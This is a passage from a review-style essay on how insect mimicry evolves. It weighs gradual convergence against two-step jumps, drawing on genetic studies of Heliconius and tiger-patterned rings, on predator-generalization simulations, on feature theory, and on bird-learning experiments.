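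Sweeps therefore confirm that selection acted on genes with large visible effects, but they do not show at which step. A sweep at *optix* could have come from the mutation that first produced a red patch or from a later one that adjusted its edge. In simulations with the population size of *H. melpomene*, Moest and colleagues could no longer detect a sweep after about 400,000 years, so the original jump into an old mimicry ring may no longer be detectable.

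The strongest sweeps were in races with small ranges. In the upper Pastaza valley of Ecuador, *H. melpomene* and *H. erato* share an unusual split forewing band, and both have strong sweeps in three colour regions. Moest and colleagues concluded that the pattern is a recent innovation in both species, probably less than 100,000 years old in *H. melpomene*, and that the two diverged from their relatives together. Under Turner's rule, by contrast, one species joins a pattern that another already has. The sweeps might not distinguish these two histories, because 100,000 years is about 400,000 generations of *Heliconius*, and Turner estimated that a version of a gene with an advantage of only 1 percent can replace another in fewer than 4,000 generations. One species could therefore have changed long before the other.

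Some *Heliconius* made the jump to a new pattern by acquiring a gene through hybridization rather than by a new mutation. The yellow bar on the hind wing passed this way from *H. melpomene* to a race of *H. cydno*, and later back to other races of *H. melpomene*. A gene acquired this way may already contain refinements that selection built up in the source species. The recipient can then gain a good likeness in one step, much as Punnett imagined, although the pattern evolved over several steps in the other species.

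### Patterns that had no ring to join

Turner's account explains how a species moves to an existing warning pattern, but not where a new one comes from, since the first butterfly to have it gains no protection from resembling other species. In *Shift happens!*, Mallet (2010) adapted the geneticist Sewall Wright's "shifting balance" theory to propose that chance sometimes helps. In a small, isolated population, an unusual pattern might become common through luck or unusual local selection. Once enough butterflies had it, the local birds would learn it, and selection would start to favour it. If it protected butterflies better than the neighbouring pattern did, it could then spread outward.

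Mallet had some evidence for this. A few *Heliconius* populations contain more than one pattern, although selection should normally eliminate the rarer one. One boundary between colour races moved rapidly over 20 years. Some similar races live in scattered places around the edge of the Amazon basin, as if a newer pattern had spread from the centre and displaced an older one.

The first stage is the difficulty, because field studies often find that a single colour gene changes fitness by more than 10 percent. Selection that strong leaves little room for chance except in very small populations, and *Heliconius* populations are not usually that small. Mallet himself thought that ordinary selection on individuals was probably the most common source of new patterns. For example, bright colours that already attract mates may become a warning once the species is distasteful. But if chance did help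 in some cases, a mutation of large effect could have become established without giving its first carriers any advantage, and a cross made today would look the same whether or not they had one.

### The tiger-patterned ring

Ben Chehida, van der Heijden and colleagues (2026) carried out the broadest genetic test of how species change their warning patterns. *Genetic parallelism underpins convergent mimicry coloration in Lepidoptera across 120 million years* covers seven butterfly species and one day-flying moth species from a mimicry ring of more than 100 species. The ring includes butterflies and day-flying moths from five families, most of which have a tiger-like pattern of orange, black and yellow. It has three versions, called orange-black, yellow band and striped, and each of the eight species studied has forms that belong to different versions.

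They first compared the genomes of 285 wild butterflies from four species (49 to 111 per species) of Ithomiini, the defended group that makes up most of the ring. In every species, the DNA differences that best predicted a yellow forewing band lay in the same part of *ivory*, a gene close to *cortex*. In three of them, a few differences within a stretch of about 1,200 to 2,100 DNA letters predicted the band perfectly. A similar comparison, with 40 to 102 butterflies per species, linked black or orange hind wings to DNA near *optix* in all four species tested.

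Experiments confirmed that these genes affect colour. In one of the species, *Mechanitis messenoides*, disabling *ivory* turned black and orange scales yellow, and disabling *optix* turned orange scales black. In young wings of the form with the yellow band, *ivory* was inactive exactly where the band would develop. Crosses between two races of *Heliconius pardalinus* linked their colour differences to the same two genes, although the orange on the hind wing also depended on a region of another chromosome.

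Each species seems to have had its own mutations in the DNA that regulates *ivory* and *optix*. The species had mostly not inherited their patterns from a common ancestor or acquired them through hybridization. Ben Chehida and colleagues concluded that species move between versions of the ring in a few large steps, and that the routes are surprisingly predictable.

That is good evidence for large genetic changes, but Orr's objection still applies. The repeated use of two genes suggests that, if changes near *ivory* and *optix* easily recolour a large part of the wing, large mutations may be common because of how wings develop, whether or not smaller ones would have failed. The study also compares versions of one ring, so it provides little evidence about how a species with a completely different pattern first joined.

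Ben Chehida and colleagues said their results clarified the dispute between Punnett, Fisher and Nicholson. They found major switches, as Punnett had expected, but they placed the modifiers next to the switches instead of scattered across the genome. In *M. messenoides*, for instance, three adjacent stretches of DNA near *optix* are each associated with black or orange in a different part of the wing. A mutation in one stretch could change one part of the pattern without changing the others. Having modifiers close to the switches might also explain why the pattern genes that Naisbit and colleagues found were more clustered than expected by chance.

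The evidence that modifiers lie beside the switches is better than the evidence that they are absent elsewhere. Samples of 40 to 111 butterflies, with most patterns scored only as present or absent, are suited to finding large effects but could easily miss small ones. Modifiers that every member of a species carries would not show up at all, for the same reason that Fryer's crosses could not reveal them in *Papilio polytes*. The crosses in *H. erato* did find smaller effects on other chromosomes. Even in the tiger-patterned ring, the black forewing tip of *Melinaea menophilus* depends on DNA near a different gene, probably *Antennapedia*. The two-step hypothesis also requires that the changes next to a switch came after the first large mutation, and the comparisons do not show this.

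The moth *Chetone histrio* fits the Charlesworths' theory of linked modifiers more closely. In Peru its striped and orange-black forms live together and differ in several parts of both wings, with no intermediates. Every moth of one form carries an inversion about a million DNA letters long, which includes *ivory*, and none of the other form does. The butterfly *Heliconius numata*, whose lineage split from the moth's about 120 million years ago, also has several forms living together and an inversion in nearly the same place. In both species the inverted version is dominant.

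In most of the other species in the ring, different forms live in different regions, and the DNA differences associated with their patterns are mostly confined to short stretches. The equations predict this contrast, because an inversion is useful mainly where different forms interbreed and recombination can break up good combinations of alleles.

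## Simulations of gradual convergence and of jumps

Crosses and genomes show how much a gene changes a pattern, but not how butterflies partway between two warning patterns would have survived. Entomologists first approached that question with arithmetic. In 1894 F. A. Dixey proposed that two defended species could evolve toward each other by "give and take" and end up with an intermediate pattern. Marshall (1908), in *On Diaposematism*, argued that only the rarer species could evolve toward the other.

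### The common species and the rare one

Marshall assumed that young birds kill a fixed number of butterflies, about 1,000, while learning each warning pattern. Species A, with 100,000 members, then loses 1 percent of them, while the equally distasteful species B, with 5,000, loses 20 percent. B therefore gains by resembling A.

He then imagined that 10,000 members of A suddenly changed so much that young birds would class them with B. That would leave 90,000 butterflies with A's pattern and 15,000 with B's. If the birds again killed 1,000 of each pattern, the changed butterflies would lose 6.7 percent and the unchanged ones 1.1 percent, so selection would remove the new form.

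A might still gain in the end, since its losses would fall from 5 percent to 3.3 percent if its 20,000 members shared one pattern with 10,000 members of B. But Marshall thought this gain was irrelevant unless the first variation already had an advantage over the ordinary form. By the same reasoning, two equally common species would never converge, because neither pattern is safer, even though sharing one would halve the losses of both.

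According to Fisher, Dixey replied that an intermediate butterfly would get the full benefit of both resemblances. Fisher thought that both men had assumed their conclusions, and that neither assumption could be true in general. Marshall assumed that a variant would lose all the protection of its old pattern before it gained any from the new one, while Dixey assumed that it would gain all the new protection before it lost any of the old.

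Fisher compared a variant of A with an equally large variant in the opposite direction, rather than with a typical member of A. He assumed that the two variants are equally common. They are also equally unlike the typical A, so they lose the same amount of its protection, but birds are more likely to mistake the one nearer B for B. If the whole species consists of such pairs, and selection favours the variant nearer B in every pair, the species' average must move toward B.

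Adding some invented details to Marshall's example shows how both men could be right. Suppose that 10,000 members of A vary slightly toward B, and that birds recognise nine-tenths of them as A and mistake the rest for B. Another 10,000 vary equally far the other way. Birds recognise nine-tenths of these as A too, but do not recognise the remaining tenth and kill half of that group. Typical members of A then lose about 1 percent, the variants nearer B lose 2.6 percent, and the opposite variants lose 5.9 percent. The variants nearer B do worse than typical members of A, as Marshall said, but the average of the survivors still shifts toward B.

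Fisher claimed only that selection must pull the common species somewhat toward the rarer one's pattern, and he expected a stronger pull on the rarer species. Marshall cites a day's catch in British Guiana that suggests how unequal the two effects could be. It included 295 butterflies from one mimicry ring, of which 253 were *Melinaea mneme* and the other 42 came from eight other species. If the catch reflects their true numbers and birds kill a fixed number of butterflies per pattern, sharing a pattern with all eight species reduces the losses of *M. mneme* by only about a seventh.

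### How near the other species has to be

The paired argument works only if birds sometimes spare a member of A because they mistake it for B. How often that happens depends on how widely they generalize.

In a simple example, species A has an average appearance of 0 on a scale and species B has an average of 4, and the protection from resembling either species falls with distance d as exp(−d²/8). A typical member of A gets 0.14 of B's protection, a variant half a unit nearer B gets 0.22, and a variant half a unit farther from B gets 0.08. Both variants lose 0.03 of the protection of A's own pattern. If the two kinds of protection add, the nearer variant has a total of 1.19, against 1.14 for the typical butterfly. The nearer variant is better protected than both the typical form and the opposite variant, so it meets even Marshall's test.

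The result changes if birds discriminate more sharply. If protection falls as exp(−d²/2), the variants get only 0.002 and 0.00004 of B's protection, and each loses 0.12 of A's. Fisher's inequality still holds, but the difference it depends on is tiny.

A can evolve all the way to B's pattern without leaving its own peak of protection, even though most of the patterns along the way might have given little protection to a butterfly born into the original population. The peak moves because each new generation of birds learns from the butterflies that are flying at the time. When A's average pattern shifts by a tenth of a unit, the peak shifts by a tenth of a unit too. A camouflaged insect would stop after a short distance, because the leaves or bark it hides against do not change with it.

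This is why an adaptive valley is a less permanent obstacle in Müllerian mimicry than in Batesian mimicry. However, the pattern has to change slowly enough for the birds to learn it as it changes, and nothing else must maintain the old pattern. A mate preference for the old colours would maintain it unless the preference changed too.

### Turner's spotted butterflies

Turner simulated the process with two species that differ in the number of white spots on their wings. Species A has zero to four spots and species B has one to five, with averages of two and three. In the first run they are equally common and equally distasteful, and the bird can tell them apart only by their spots. The bird learns by the same rules as in Turner's other simulation, but it also generalizes. A bad meal cuts the probability of attack to a fifth for butterflies with the same number of spots and to two-fifths for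 those with one spot more or fewer, and does not change it for the rest.

After 5,000 encounters, the survivors of each species were on average 0.028 spots closer to the other species than before, so the gap between the species narrowed by 0.056 spots in one generation.

An invented distribution illustrates the cause. Suppose A has zero to four spots and B has one to five, with the spot numbers in each species occurring in the proportions 1 : 4 : 6 : 4 : 1. Together, the two species contribute 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 parts to the classes from zero to five spots. Members of A with one spot and with three are equally far from A's average, but the bird meets three-spotted butterflies twice as often as one-spotted ones, so it learns to avoid them better. These two forms of A are Fisher's paired variants, and they differ in protection only because B is present.

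Turner then made species A palatable. Now both species did better with more spots, because a butterfly with many spots was more likely to be the distasteful one. The mimic's average rose from 2.00 to 2.22 and the model's from 3.00 to 3.12, which narrowed the gap by 0.10 of a spot, nearly twice as much as in the Müllerian pair. The model was evolving away from its mimic, but the mimic gained more from each extra spot and was catching up. A large mutation would help the model escape only if the new pattern happened to match another well-protected mimicry ring, since birds would not know it otherwise.

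Marshall had also expected Batesian mimics to be more accurate than Müllerian ones. He reasoned that only inexperienced birds, which are most numerous in summer, select for Müllerian mimicry, while experienced birds can pick out poor Batesian mimics all year. Turner's result does not depend on seasons or on differences between birds.

The figures describe the survivors, not their offspring, and if only half of the variation in spot number were inherited, the next generation would shift by half as much. More importantly, the two species already overlapped in four of the six spot classes. If A had ranged from zero to two spots and B from five to seven, no member of A would have been within one spot of any member of B, and the species would not have converged. Turner chose this narrow range of generalization so that the program would fit on his calculator, and he thought that real birds probably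 generalize much more widely. His simulation is good evidence that selection can refine a likeness in both kinds of mimicry, but it could not test how a likeness begins between species that look very different.

### When the nastier species should escape

The mutual approach also depends on how a bird's caution wears off. In Turner's model, the bird forgets with time. In 1976, Huheey had modelled a bird that instead avoids a fixed number of similar butterflies after a bad meal and then tries another. Under that rule, the more distasteful of two defended species is always harmed by the resemblance, so Müllerian mimicry in the usual sense does not exist. Turner considered the rule very unlikely because it requires a bird to count the butterflies it lets pass.

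Hunger is a more ordinary source of conflict. Fisher described experienced birds that are hungry enough to eat a moderately distasteful species but not a very distasteful one. If these birds confuse the two, the worse-tasting species loses and the other gains, as in Batesian mimicry. When inexperienced birds know one pattern but not the other, confusion protects the species they have yet to learn about. Whether the worse-tasting species evolves towards the other or away from it depends on how often each situation arises. The birds in Turner's simulation never became hungrier, so it is unsurprising that he found no tendency for one defended species to evolve away from another.

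A model that moves away from its mimic may end up closer to another defended species. Franks and Noble (2003), in *Batesian mimics influence mimicry ring evolution*, simulated prey whose colours could evolve, and found that Batesian mimics can start Müllerian mimicry between other species and encourage whole mimicry rings to converge. Turner's figures suggest one way this could happen. His model shifted by 0.12 of a spot in one generation of selection, and if it kept moving, it could come within the range where birds confuse it with another defended species. It would then cross the gap between two warning patterns without a large mutation, but only if the mimic happened to push it in the right direction.

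### A mixture of predators

In *Müllerian mimicry*, Balogh and Leimar (2005) tested whether Fisher's process could also bring together species that start far apart. They simulated communities of individual predators and two types of defended prey whose appearance evolved along a single dimension. When all predators generalized to the same extent, prey that started out fairly similar converged gradually. When some predators generalized more widely than others, prey converged even from large initial differences.

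The two generalization curves used above show why a mixture helps. The table gives the pull on a typical member of A, which is the extra protection it would gain from B per unit of movement toward B. The figures are invented, not output from the simulations.

| Distance between the species | Sharp predators, exp(−d²/2) | Broad predators, exp(−d²/8) | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
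| 3 | 0.033 | 0.243 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.303 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.221 | 0.414 |

At a distance of 4, nearly all the selection for convergence comes from predators that generalize broadly, because they still confuse the two species. At a distance of 1, selection from predators that discriminate sharply is stronger and refines the resemblance, because only they still notice the difference.

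The strength of these pulls gives a rough estimate of how long convergence would take. In each generation, a species' average moves by its heritable variance times the slope of the logarithm of survival. Suppose that full protection raises survival by 10 percent and that the heritable variation in each species has a standard deviation of a tenth of a unit. The gap would then shrink from 4 units to 3 in about 3,000 generations with broad predators, just under 6,000 with an even mixture, and about 100,000 with sharp predators alone. Even 100,000 generations is not impossibly long for a butterfly with several generations a year. But with sharp predators alone, the initial pull would be so weak that almost any opposing selection, such as a slight preference among mates, would stop convergence.

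The size of the mutations also matters. With the even mixture at a distance of 4, a mutation that moves a member of A half a unit toward B makes it worse protected than the typical member of A, because it loses more protection against the sharp predators than it gains against the broad ones. A mutation of less than about a quarter of a unit makes it better protected. The two species are equally well protected here, so a jump all the way to B's pattern would bring no benefit. Gradual convergence can therefore happen even where neither species would jump under Turner's rule that a species jumps toward a better protected pattern.

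Balogh and Leimar found that the outcome depended on how each prey type mutated, as well as on how much each gained from mimicry. Selection can act only on the variation a species has. If A had four times the heritable variance of B and selection on both were equally strong, A would cover four-fifths of the gap even if the two were equally common. So a species that has changed little, as *Amata phegea* seems to have done beside the burnet moth, may have been better protected than the other species, or it may have had less variation.

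They concluded that Fisher's process with a spectrum of predators is a realistic alternative to the two-step hypothesis. Selection against unusual forms is also less of an obstacle to this process, since no butterfly ever has to survive with a pattern that is strange to every predator. The weak point is the assumption that enough predators generalize widely. Crab spiders and mantises discriminated poorly in the tests with printed insects, which gives this assumption some support, but such predators would help to start mimicry only if they also learn to avoid distasteful butterflies and kill enough of them to affect their evolution.

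### Pointed curves and variable populations

All the curves so far are bell-shaped and therefore almost flat at the top, so a butterfly that differs slightly from the average loses very little protection. Fisher expected a shape like this because he thought that birds' errors of perception would roughly follow the normal curve, as human errors do, and that measurable traits of the insects usually follow it too.

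Suppose instead that protection falls from a sharp peak, as exp(−d/2), which gives the same 0.14 at a distance of 4 as the broad bell curve. A variant half a unit nearer B now keeps 0.78 of A's protection and gets 0.17 of B's, for a total of 0.95, against 1.14 for a typical butterfly. A smaller mutation would also fail, because close to A's average each step toward B loses protection about seven times as fast as it gains it. If the species are equally well protected, no single mutant in a uniform population can start the move toward B, even if B is much closer than 4 units.

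The same curve gives a different result if the population already varies. Suppose half of A's members are half a unit nearer to B than the average, and the other half are half a unit farther away. Birds learn about both forms, so each gets 0.80 of A's protection. With the protection from B added, the nearer form has a total of 0.98 and the farther form 0.91, so the nearer form takes over.

Marshall's comparison, between a variant and the typical form, is thus right for a rare mutant in a uniform population, while Fisher's, between opposite variants, suits a population with plenty of both. Ruxton, Franks and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Implications of the Form of Predator Generalization for Aposematic Signals*, reanalysed two earlier sets of equations and came to a similar view. They argued that the shape of the generalization curve, in combination with the kind of variation in the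 prey, can matter in certain circumstances. They also showed that Fisher's process is particularly efficient when a population has plenty of standing genetic variation, meaning differences that already exist rather than new mutations.

It is uncertain how much of that variation a warning pattern retains, because birds attack unusual forms, which tends to keep a defended species uniform. Variation too slight for birds to notice could survive this selection, but it would also do little at first to make them confuse one species with another.

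### When predators compare several traits

Butterflies differ in several components that a bird may notice, such as colour, size, wing shape, pattern and manner of flight. In *The evolution of multi-component mimicry*, Franks and Sherratt (2006) extended Balogh and Leimar's approach to predators that generalize along several such components at once. They found that gradual evolution became less likely as the number of components increased, unless the predators generalized widely over all of them. The two-step route, a jump followed by gradual refinement, could produce Müllerian mimicry under every condition they tested.

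The broad bell curve reproduces the effect of extra components. Suppose two species differ by 2 units in each of several traits, and a bird multiplies together its willingness to overlook each difference. With one trait, a typical member of A gets 61% of B's protection. With two traits it gets 37%, with four 14%, and with eight only 2%. When there are eight traits, improving one adds very little protection, because the bird still sees the other seven differences.

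If the bird generalized twice as widely on all eight traits, the protection would go back up to 0.37. But if it did so on seven and judged the eighth by the sharp curve, the protection would be only 0.06. Wide generalization has to extend to all the traits because strictness on one can remove most of the benefit of tolerance on the others.

A mutation that matched six of the eight traits at once would raise the protection from 0.02 to 0.37. A small improvement in either remaining trait would then add about twenty times as much protection as before, so refinement could begin. Whether the mutant spread would still depend on how well protected its old pattern was.

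The number of traits matters in this example because each trait adds to the total difference between the species. If the total were held constant, the bell curve would give the same protection for one trait as for eight. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence against the gradual hypothesis when two species differ in many independent ways than when they are already alike in most respects. This fits Turner's division between species similar enough to converge gradually and those that need a jump.

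The two-step route succeeded in every test, which means that mimicry can evolve if a suitable large mutation occurs, but the tests do not show how often such mutations occur in nature. Fisher considered it a serious weakness of sudden origins that they involved "the definite improbability of hitting off a good resemblance at one shot". The two-step hypothesis reduces that improbability because it requires the large mutation to produce only a rough likeness. Genes such as *optix*, and hybridization between species, may reduce it further, but neither shows how often a single change matches six traits in eight.

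Balogh and Leimar's result and Franks and Sherratt's are compatible, because in both, gradual convergence depends on wide generalization. They point to different histories because Balogh and Leimar let prey differ along a single dimension, with some predators that generalized broadly, while Franks and Sherratt added dimensions on which predators could tell the species apart. The later paper, by Ruxton, Franks, Balogh and Leimar, added the supply of variation as another condition. The remaining dispute is mostly about how many traits real predators use and how much difference they tolerate in each. The first step would be much easier if a bird classified prey by one conspicuous trait and ignored the others than if it gave eight traits equal weight.

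## One conspicuous trait as the first step

A species that evolves into a mimic may at first differ from its model in colour, markings, wing shape, size and manner of flight. One mutation is unlikely to change all of these in the right direction. Franks and Sherratt found that gradual mimicry becomes less likely when predators compare more traits. A single jump is also less likely when it has to match more traits.

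Invented figures can show how quickly the odds of a match fall as the number of traits rises. Suppose that a mutation giving a good match in one trait occurs once in 100,000 births, and that a million insects are born in each generation. About ten of them will match the model in that trait. Matches in two traits at once, through separate mutations, will occur about once in 10,000 generations, and matches in three about once in a billion generations. A gene such as *optix* can recolour a large part of a wing, but it is unlikely to also change the wing's shape and how the butterfly flies.

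Balogh, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues (2010) proposed a solution to this problem in *Feature theory and the two-step hypothesis of Müllerian mimicry evolution*. They argued that the first mutation has to make its carrier resemble the other species only in a trait that predators use to sort their prey.

### Sorting prey by a feature

Feature theory calls such a trait a feature. A bird that falls ill after eating a red butterfly may then treat all red butterflies as alike and avoid them, whatever the shape of their wings. The bird can still see the shape but does not use it to decide which butterflies to avoid.

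The idea comes from human psychology, and Leimar, Tullberg and Mallet (2012), in *Mimicry, Saltational Evolution, and the Crossing of Fitness Valleys*, cite two of its sources. Amos Tversky proposed in 1977 that people judge how alike two things are by weighing the features they share against the features that only one of them has, instead of measuring a distance between them. Anne Treisman's 1980 work on attention explains why a single feature might dominate. People spot one red shape among green ones at a glance, but take longer to find a particular combination of colour and shape. Neither theory was about birds, but a bird with only a moment to decide might also rely on a single feature because it is quicker to spot.

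Predators can sort prey by features and also generalize over the prey's whole appearance, as the virtual predators did in simulations by Balogh and colleagues. Each prey individual had several traits that could evolve. An initial jump toward the other species in one trait, which the predators used as a feature, made it easier for mimicry to evolve in all of them.

An invented rule shows how the two kinds of judgement could work together. Take again two species, A and B, that differ by 2 units in each of eight traits, and let the protection that an insect gets from resembling B be

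½F + ½·exp(−D²/8)

F is 1 if the insect has B's feature, say its colour, and 0 otherwise. D² is the sum of the squared differences from B over all eight traits. The table compares this predator with one that judges only by overall similarity, exp(−D²/8). Colour is the first trait to match.

| Traits that match B | Overall similarity only | Feature and overall similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
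| 1 (colour) | 0.030 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.568 |
| 6 | 0.368 | 0.684 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A mutation that matches the model's colour adds almost no protection against a predator that judges only by overall similarity, but it provides half of the possible protection against one that sorts prey by colour. Matching any one of the other seven traits instead would raise protection only from 0.009 to 0.015, so the jump has to occur in the trait the predator sorts by.

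A defended insect also loses some protection when it changes colour, because birds that knew its old pattern no longer put it in that category. Suppose that B's pattern protects twice as well as A's, that birds judge resemblance to A by the same rule, and that an insect's total protection is the sum of what it gets from resembling each pattern. A typical member of A then has a total of 1.02, and a mutant with B's colour has 1.33. A mutant with a colour halfway between has only 0.47, because birds put it in neither category. A single change of colour therefore crosses a valley in protection. The jump fails if B's pattern protects less than about 1.4 times as well as A's, so Turner's rule that species jump toward the better protected pattern still applies.

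Balogh and colleagues thought that feature theory could also explain how mimicry rings form. A species would join a ring by acquiring the ring's feature, and later come to resemble the other members in other ways. This would help explain why insects as differently built as butterflies and day-flying moths can belong to the same ring.

### Feature saltation in palatable species

Gamberale-Stille, Balogh and colleagues extended the theory to Batesian mimicry in *Feature saltation and the evolution of mimicry* (2012). Nobody had established which aspects of predator psychology make the first mutant look similar enough to its model. They proposed that the mutant has acquired a trait by which predators recognise unsuitable prey, a change they called feature saltation. This is a much smaller claim than Punnett's, because the mutant makes the leap in one trait and can keep the rest of its ancestor's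 pattern.

They supported the theory with evolutionary simulations and reconstructed what the first mimic might have looked like in important cases of Batesian mimicry. A reconstruction can show that a plausible first mimic lies one change away from a supposed ancestor, but not that birds avoided such an insect. It also depends on having chosen the right ancestor.

The theory may also explain why so many mimics remain imperfect. If predators sort prey into categories, a passable mimic falls into a different category from a non-mimic, but a slightly better mimic gains little more. In the table, matching the colour adds about 0.51 to an insect's protection, while matching a second trait adds only 0.01. An opposing disadvantage equal to 2 percent of the mimic's protection would be enough to stop refinement there. The sorting that makes the first step easy can also make the second step slow,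 so this part of the theory both supports and complicates the two-step hypothesis.

Adaptive valleys also occur outside mimicry, and there are few ways to cross them. A population might cross one by chance, as Mallet proposed for small *Heliconius* populations. Several mutations could in principle arise and spread together, but at ordinary mutation rates this almost never happens. The remaining possibility is a single large mutation, and the usual objection is that a big random change to a working animal nearly always does harm.

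Feature saltation avoids much of that objection. The fitness of a warning pattern depends on how predators respond to it, and their response can change abruptly even when the insect has changed little. A butterfly with a different pigment flies, feeds and digests as before. Baxter, Johnston and Jiggins (2009), in *Butterfly speciation and the distribution of gene effect sizes fixed during adaptation*, likewise expected major genes to matter more in mimicry than in other kinds of adaptation. They thought a new Müllerian pattern "almost certainly" needs a major mutation to provide the first similarity, whereas Orr's adaptive walks describe a climb to a peak already within reach. However, their argument assumes a fitness valley, so it is not evidence that one exists.

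### What blue tits learn

This first step depends on whether real predators judge prey by one trait. In *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues (2014) tested blue tits with artificial prey that had three prominent traits: colour, pattern and shape. The birds learned to tell a model from other prey that differed from it in all three. They then met perfect mimics and mimics that shared only one trait with the model.

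The birds avoided the colour mimics about as much as the perfect ones. Mimics that had only the model's pattern or only its shape gained no protection from the resemblance. The experimenters also tested each trait separately, in case pattern and shape had failed because blue tits could not see or remember them well enough. The birds learned all three traits, but colour fastest.

Psychologists call this overshadowing. When several cues predict the same outcome, an animal learns mostly about the one it notices most readily and little about the rest. The pattern mimics failed because the birds could already tell the prey apart by colour and so had learned little about pattern.

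Colour does not always outweigh other traits by so much. In *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits*, blue tits learned to recognise an unrewarded model with a black trait and a blue trait. When the two were about equally salient, a mimic needed both traits to do well. When the experimenters changed the colours of the rewarded prey so that blue stood out more, blue alone was enough. So whether a one-trait jump can start mimicry depends on both the model and the other prey that birds compare it with.

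Other birds behave similarly. In *I remember you! Multicomponent warning signals and predator memory*, great tits learned to distinguish prey that differed in both colour and pattern. Four weeks later, birds shown only the colour chose as well as birds shown the full signal, while those shown only the pattern did worse. The groups had not differed in a test the day after training, so the later gap probably reflects the priority the birds gave to colour, not a difference in how well each group had learned. Chicks also gave colour the most weight when Taylor and colleagues tested them with printed insects.

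In *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry*, bumblebees that found sugar in blue artificial flowers ignored the other cues, but bees that found unpleasant compounds in them did not. The trait a mimic shares with its model is one that predators associate with a bad experience, so an experiment in which the model is empty rather than distasteful may exaggerate how far one trait overrides the rest. Birds may not behave like bees looking for nectar, but the result makes it worth checking whether a bird still relies on one trait when the model tastes foul.

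### Black wings as the first step

The most direct test of feature saltation uses the black swallowtail, *Papilio polyxenes*, whose black colour depends on a single dominant gene. In *Learning of salient prey traits explains Batesian mimicry evolution*, Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues (2018) supposed that black was the butterfly's first mimetic trait. They gave wild-caught birds prey made with real butterfly wings. To represent the first mutant, they used wings from hybrids of *P. polyxenes* and the yellow *P. machaon*, because these hybrids are black but do not closely resemble the model, *Battus philenor*.

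They made three predictions from the earlier work on learning, and the results supported all three. First, black should be highly salient, so that birds readily distinguish the mutant from anything like *P. machaon*. Otherwise the mutation would not have moved the butterfly out of the category of edible yellow prey. Second, the difference between the mutant and the model should be moderately salient, because selection could not reduce a difference that birds never noticed. Third, the difference between today's *P. polyxenes* and the model should have very low salience, which would explain why improvement has levelled off.

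This is better evidence than the reconstructions because birds were the judges and the predictions could have failed. For example, if the birds had found the mutant hard to tell from *P. machaon*, black would have been a poor candidate for the first step. The middle prediction also distinguishes the two-step hypothesis from Punnett's view that the first mutant was already as good a mimic as the present form.

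The hybrid is an imperfect stand-in for the first mutant, however, because half of its genes come from *P. polyxenes*, including one copy of any modifiers that have improved the mimicry since black appeared. It may therefore look more like the model than the first mutant did, which would make the first step seem easier than it was. Breeding black butterflies back to *P. machaon* for several generations would allow a stricter test. After four such crosses, an average of about 3 percent of the genome would come from *P. polyxenes*, apart from the region around the gene for black.

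The real first mutant also had to live among its yellow relatives. Veselý (2010), in *Newly emerged Batesian mimicry protects only unfamiliar prey*, tested how well a new warning signal works when the predator already knows the species from which the mimic evolved. The signal protected only unfamiliar prey. A bird that often eats the ancestor may recognise the mutant as the same prey despite its new colour. This limits feature saltation to cases where the ancestor is uncommon or the new trait is striking enough to override what the bird knows about the rest of the insect.

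### Ants and the spiders that resemble them

Many harmless spiders resemble ants, although their bodies differ greatly from an ant's, with eight legs, no antennae and no narrow waist. Szabó, Váňová and colleagues (2025) used these mimics in a test reported in *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*. They trained 36 wild-caught great tits with photographs on small cards. Under each photograph of an ordinary spider was a piece of mealworm, and under each photograph of an ant was a piece injected with bitter quinine. One group of birds saw only black ants, and the other also saw black-and-reddish ones. Most birds needed about 12 daily sessions to reach the required standard of 85 percent correct choices on three days.

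The birds then saw eight species of ant-mimicking spider, all with palatable mealworm. One of these, *Micaria sociabilis*, has reddish colouring, but human observers do not consider it a good mimic. Most birds that knew only black ants attacked it, while birds that had learned about reddish ants tended to avoid it. Feature theory predicts this difference, since only the colours of the ants had differed in training.

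By contrast, both groups of great tits avoided *Myrmarachne formicaria* equally. This spider is also partly reddish, but its shape is much more like an ant's. An accurate shape was apparently enough to deter birds that had never seen a reddish ant. These great tits could therefore class a spider as an ant by either its colour or its shape, and colour mattered most when the shape was a poor match.

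The evidence for the colour effect is modest. The two groups differed significantly for only one of the eight species, *M. sociabilis* (p = 0.02). If the eight comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. On the second day, the difference was in the same direction but fell just short of significance. The experiment also used still photographs, whereas many ant mimics walk like ants and wave their front legs like antennae.

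Measurements of more than 70 ant-mimicking species are consistent with this idea. Pekár, Martišová and colleagues (2022), in *Mimetic accuracy and co-evolution of mimetic traits in ant-mimicking species*, found that colour and movement match the ants better than shape and size do. In spiders, colour seems to compensate for a poor match in shape. Predators may have responded most to colour, but colour may also evolve more easily than a narrow waist. The measurements cannot separate these explanations.

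### Naming the trait in advance

This ambiguity is the main danger for feature theory. Almost any mimic matches its model better in some traits than in others. If biologists call the best match the feature and say that predators ignore the rest, the theory will fit every case, so it won't explain any of them.

Comparisons of living insects can give a misleading picture of which trait mimics evolved first. In *Which traits do observers use to distinguish Batesian mimics*, Taylor, Warrin and colleagues showed people images of wasps and hoverflies in which only certain traits were visible. People learned to separate the two groups by shape but not by the patterns on the abdomen, although those patterns contained useful information. Colour differed relatively little between the groups, which suggests that selection had acted on it more strongly. Colour could therefore have been the decisive trait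 at the start and become useless for telling the groups apart because the mimics had matched it, in which case a test of living species alone might wrongly point to shape. Experimenters who want to find the first feature have to offer predators the probable ancestor as well as the mimic, as the swallowtail experiment did.

Predators may also differ in which traits they use to sort prey. If half the birds in a wood sort by colour and half by shape, a mutant with the right colour escapes only half of them. The traits a predator uses can also change with its surroundings. In *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity* (Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2019), people hunting virtual prey relied more on one key trait when the prey were more diverse, even though this led to some mistakes. If birds do the same, one-trait mimics should become established more easily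 where there are many prey species in fairly even numbers. Field biologists could test this prediction without first determining which trait matters.

Imperfect mimicry alone is weak evidence that predators recognize prey by particular features, because it has other possible explanations. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) discusses both categorization and a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A hurried bird may avoid anything roughly like a wasp because a closer look takes too long. It could be judging overall similarity, without giving any one trait special importance.

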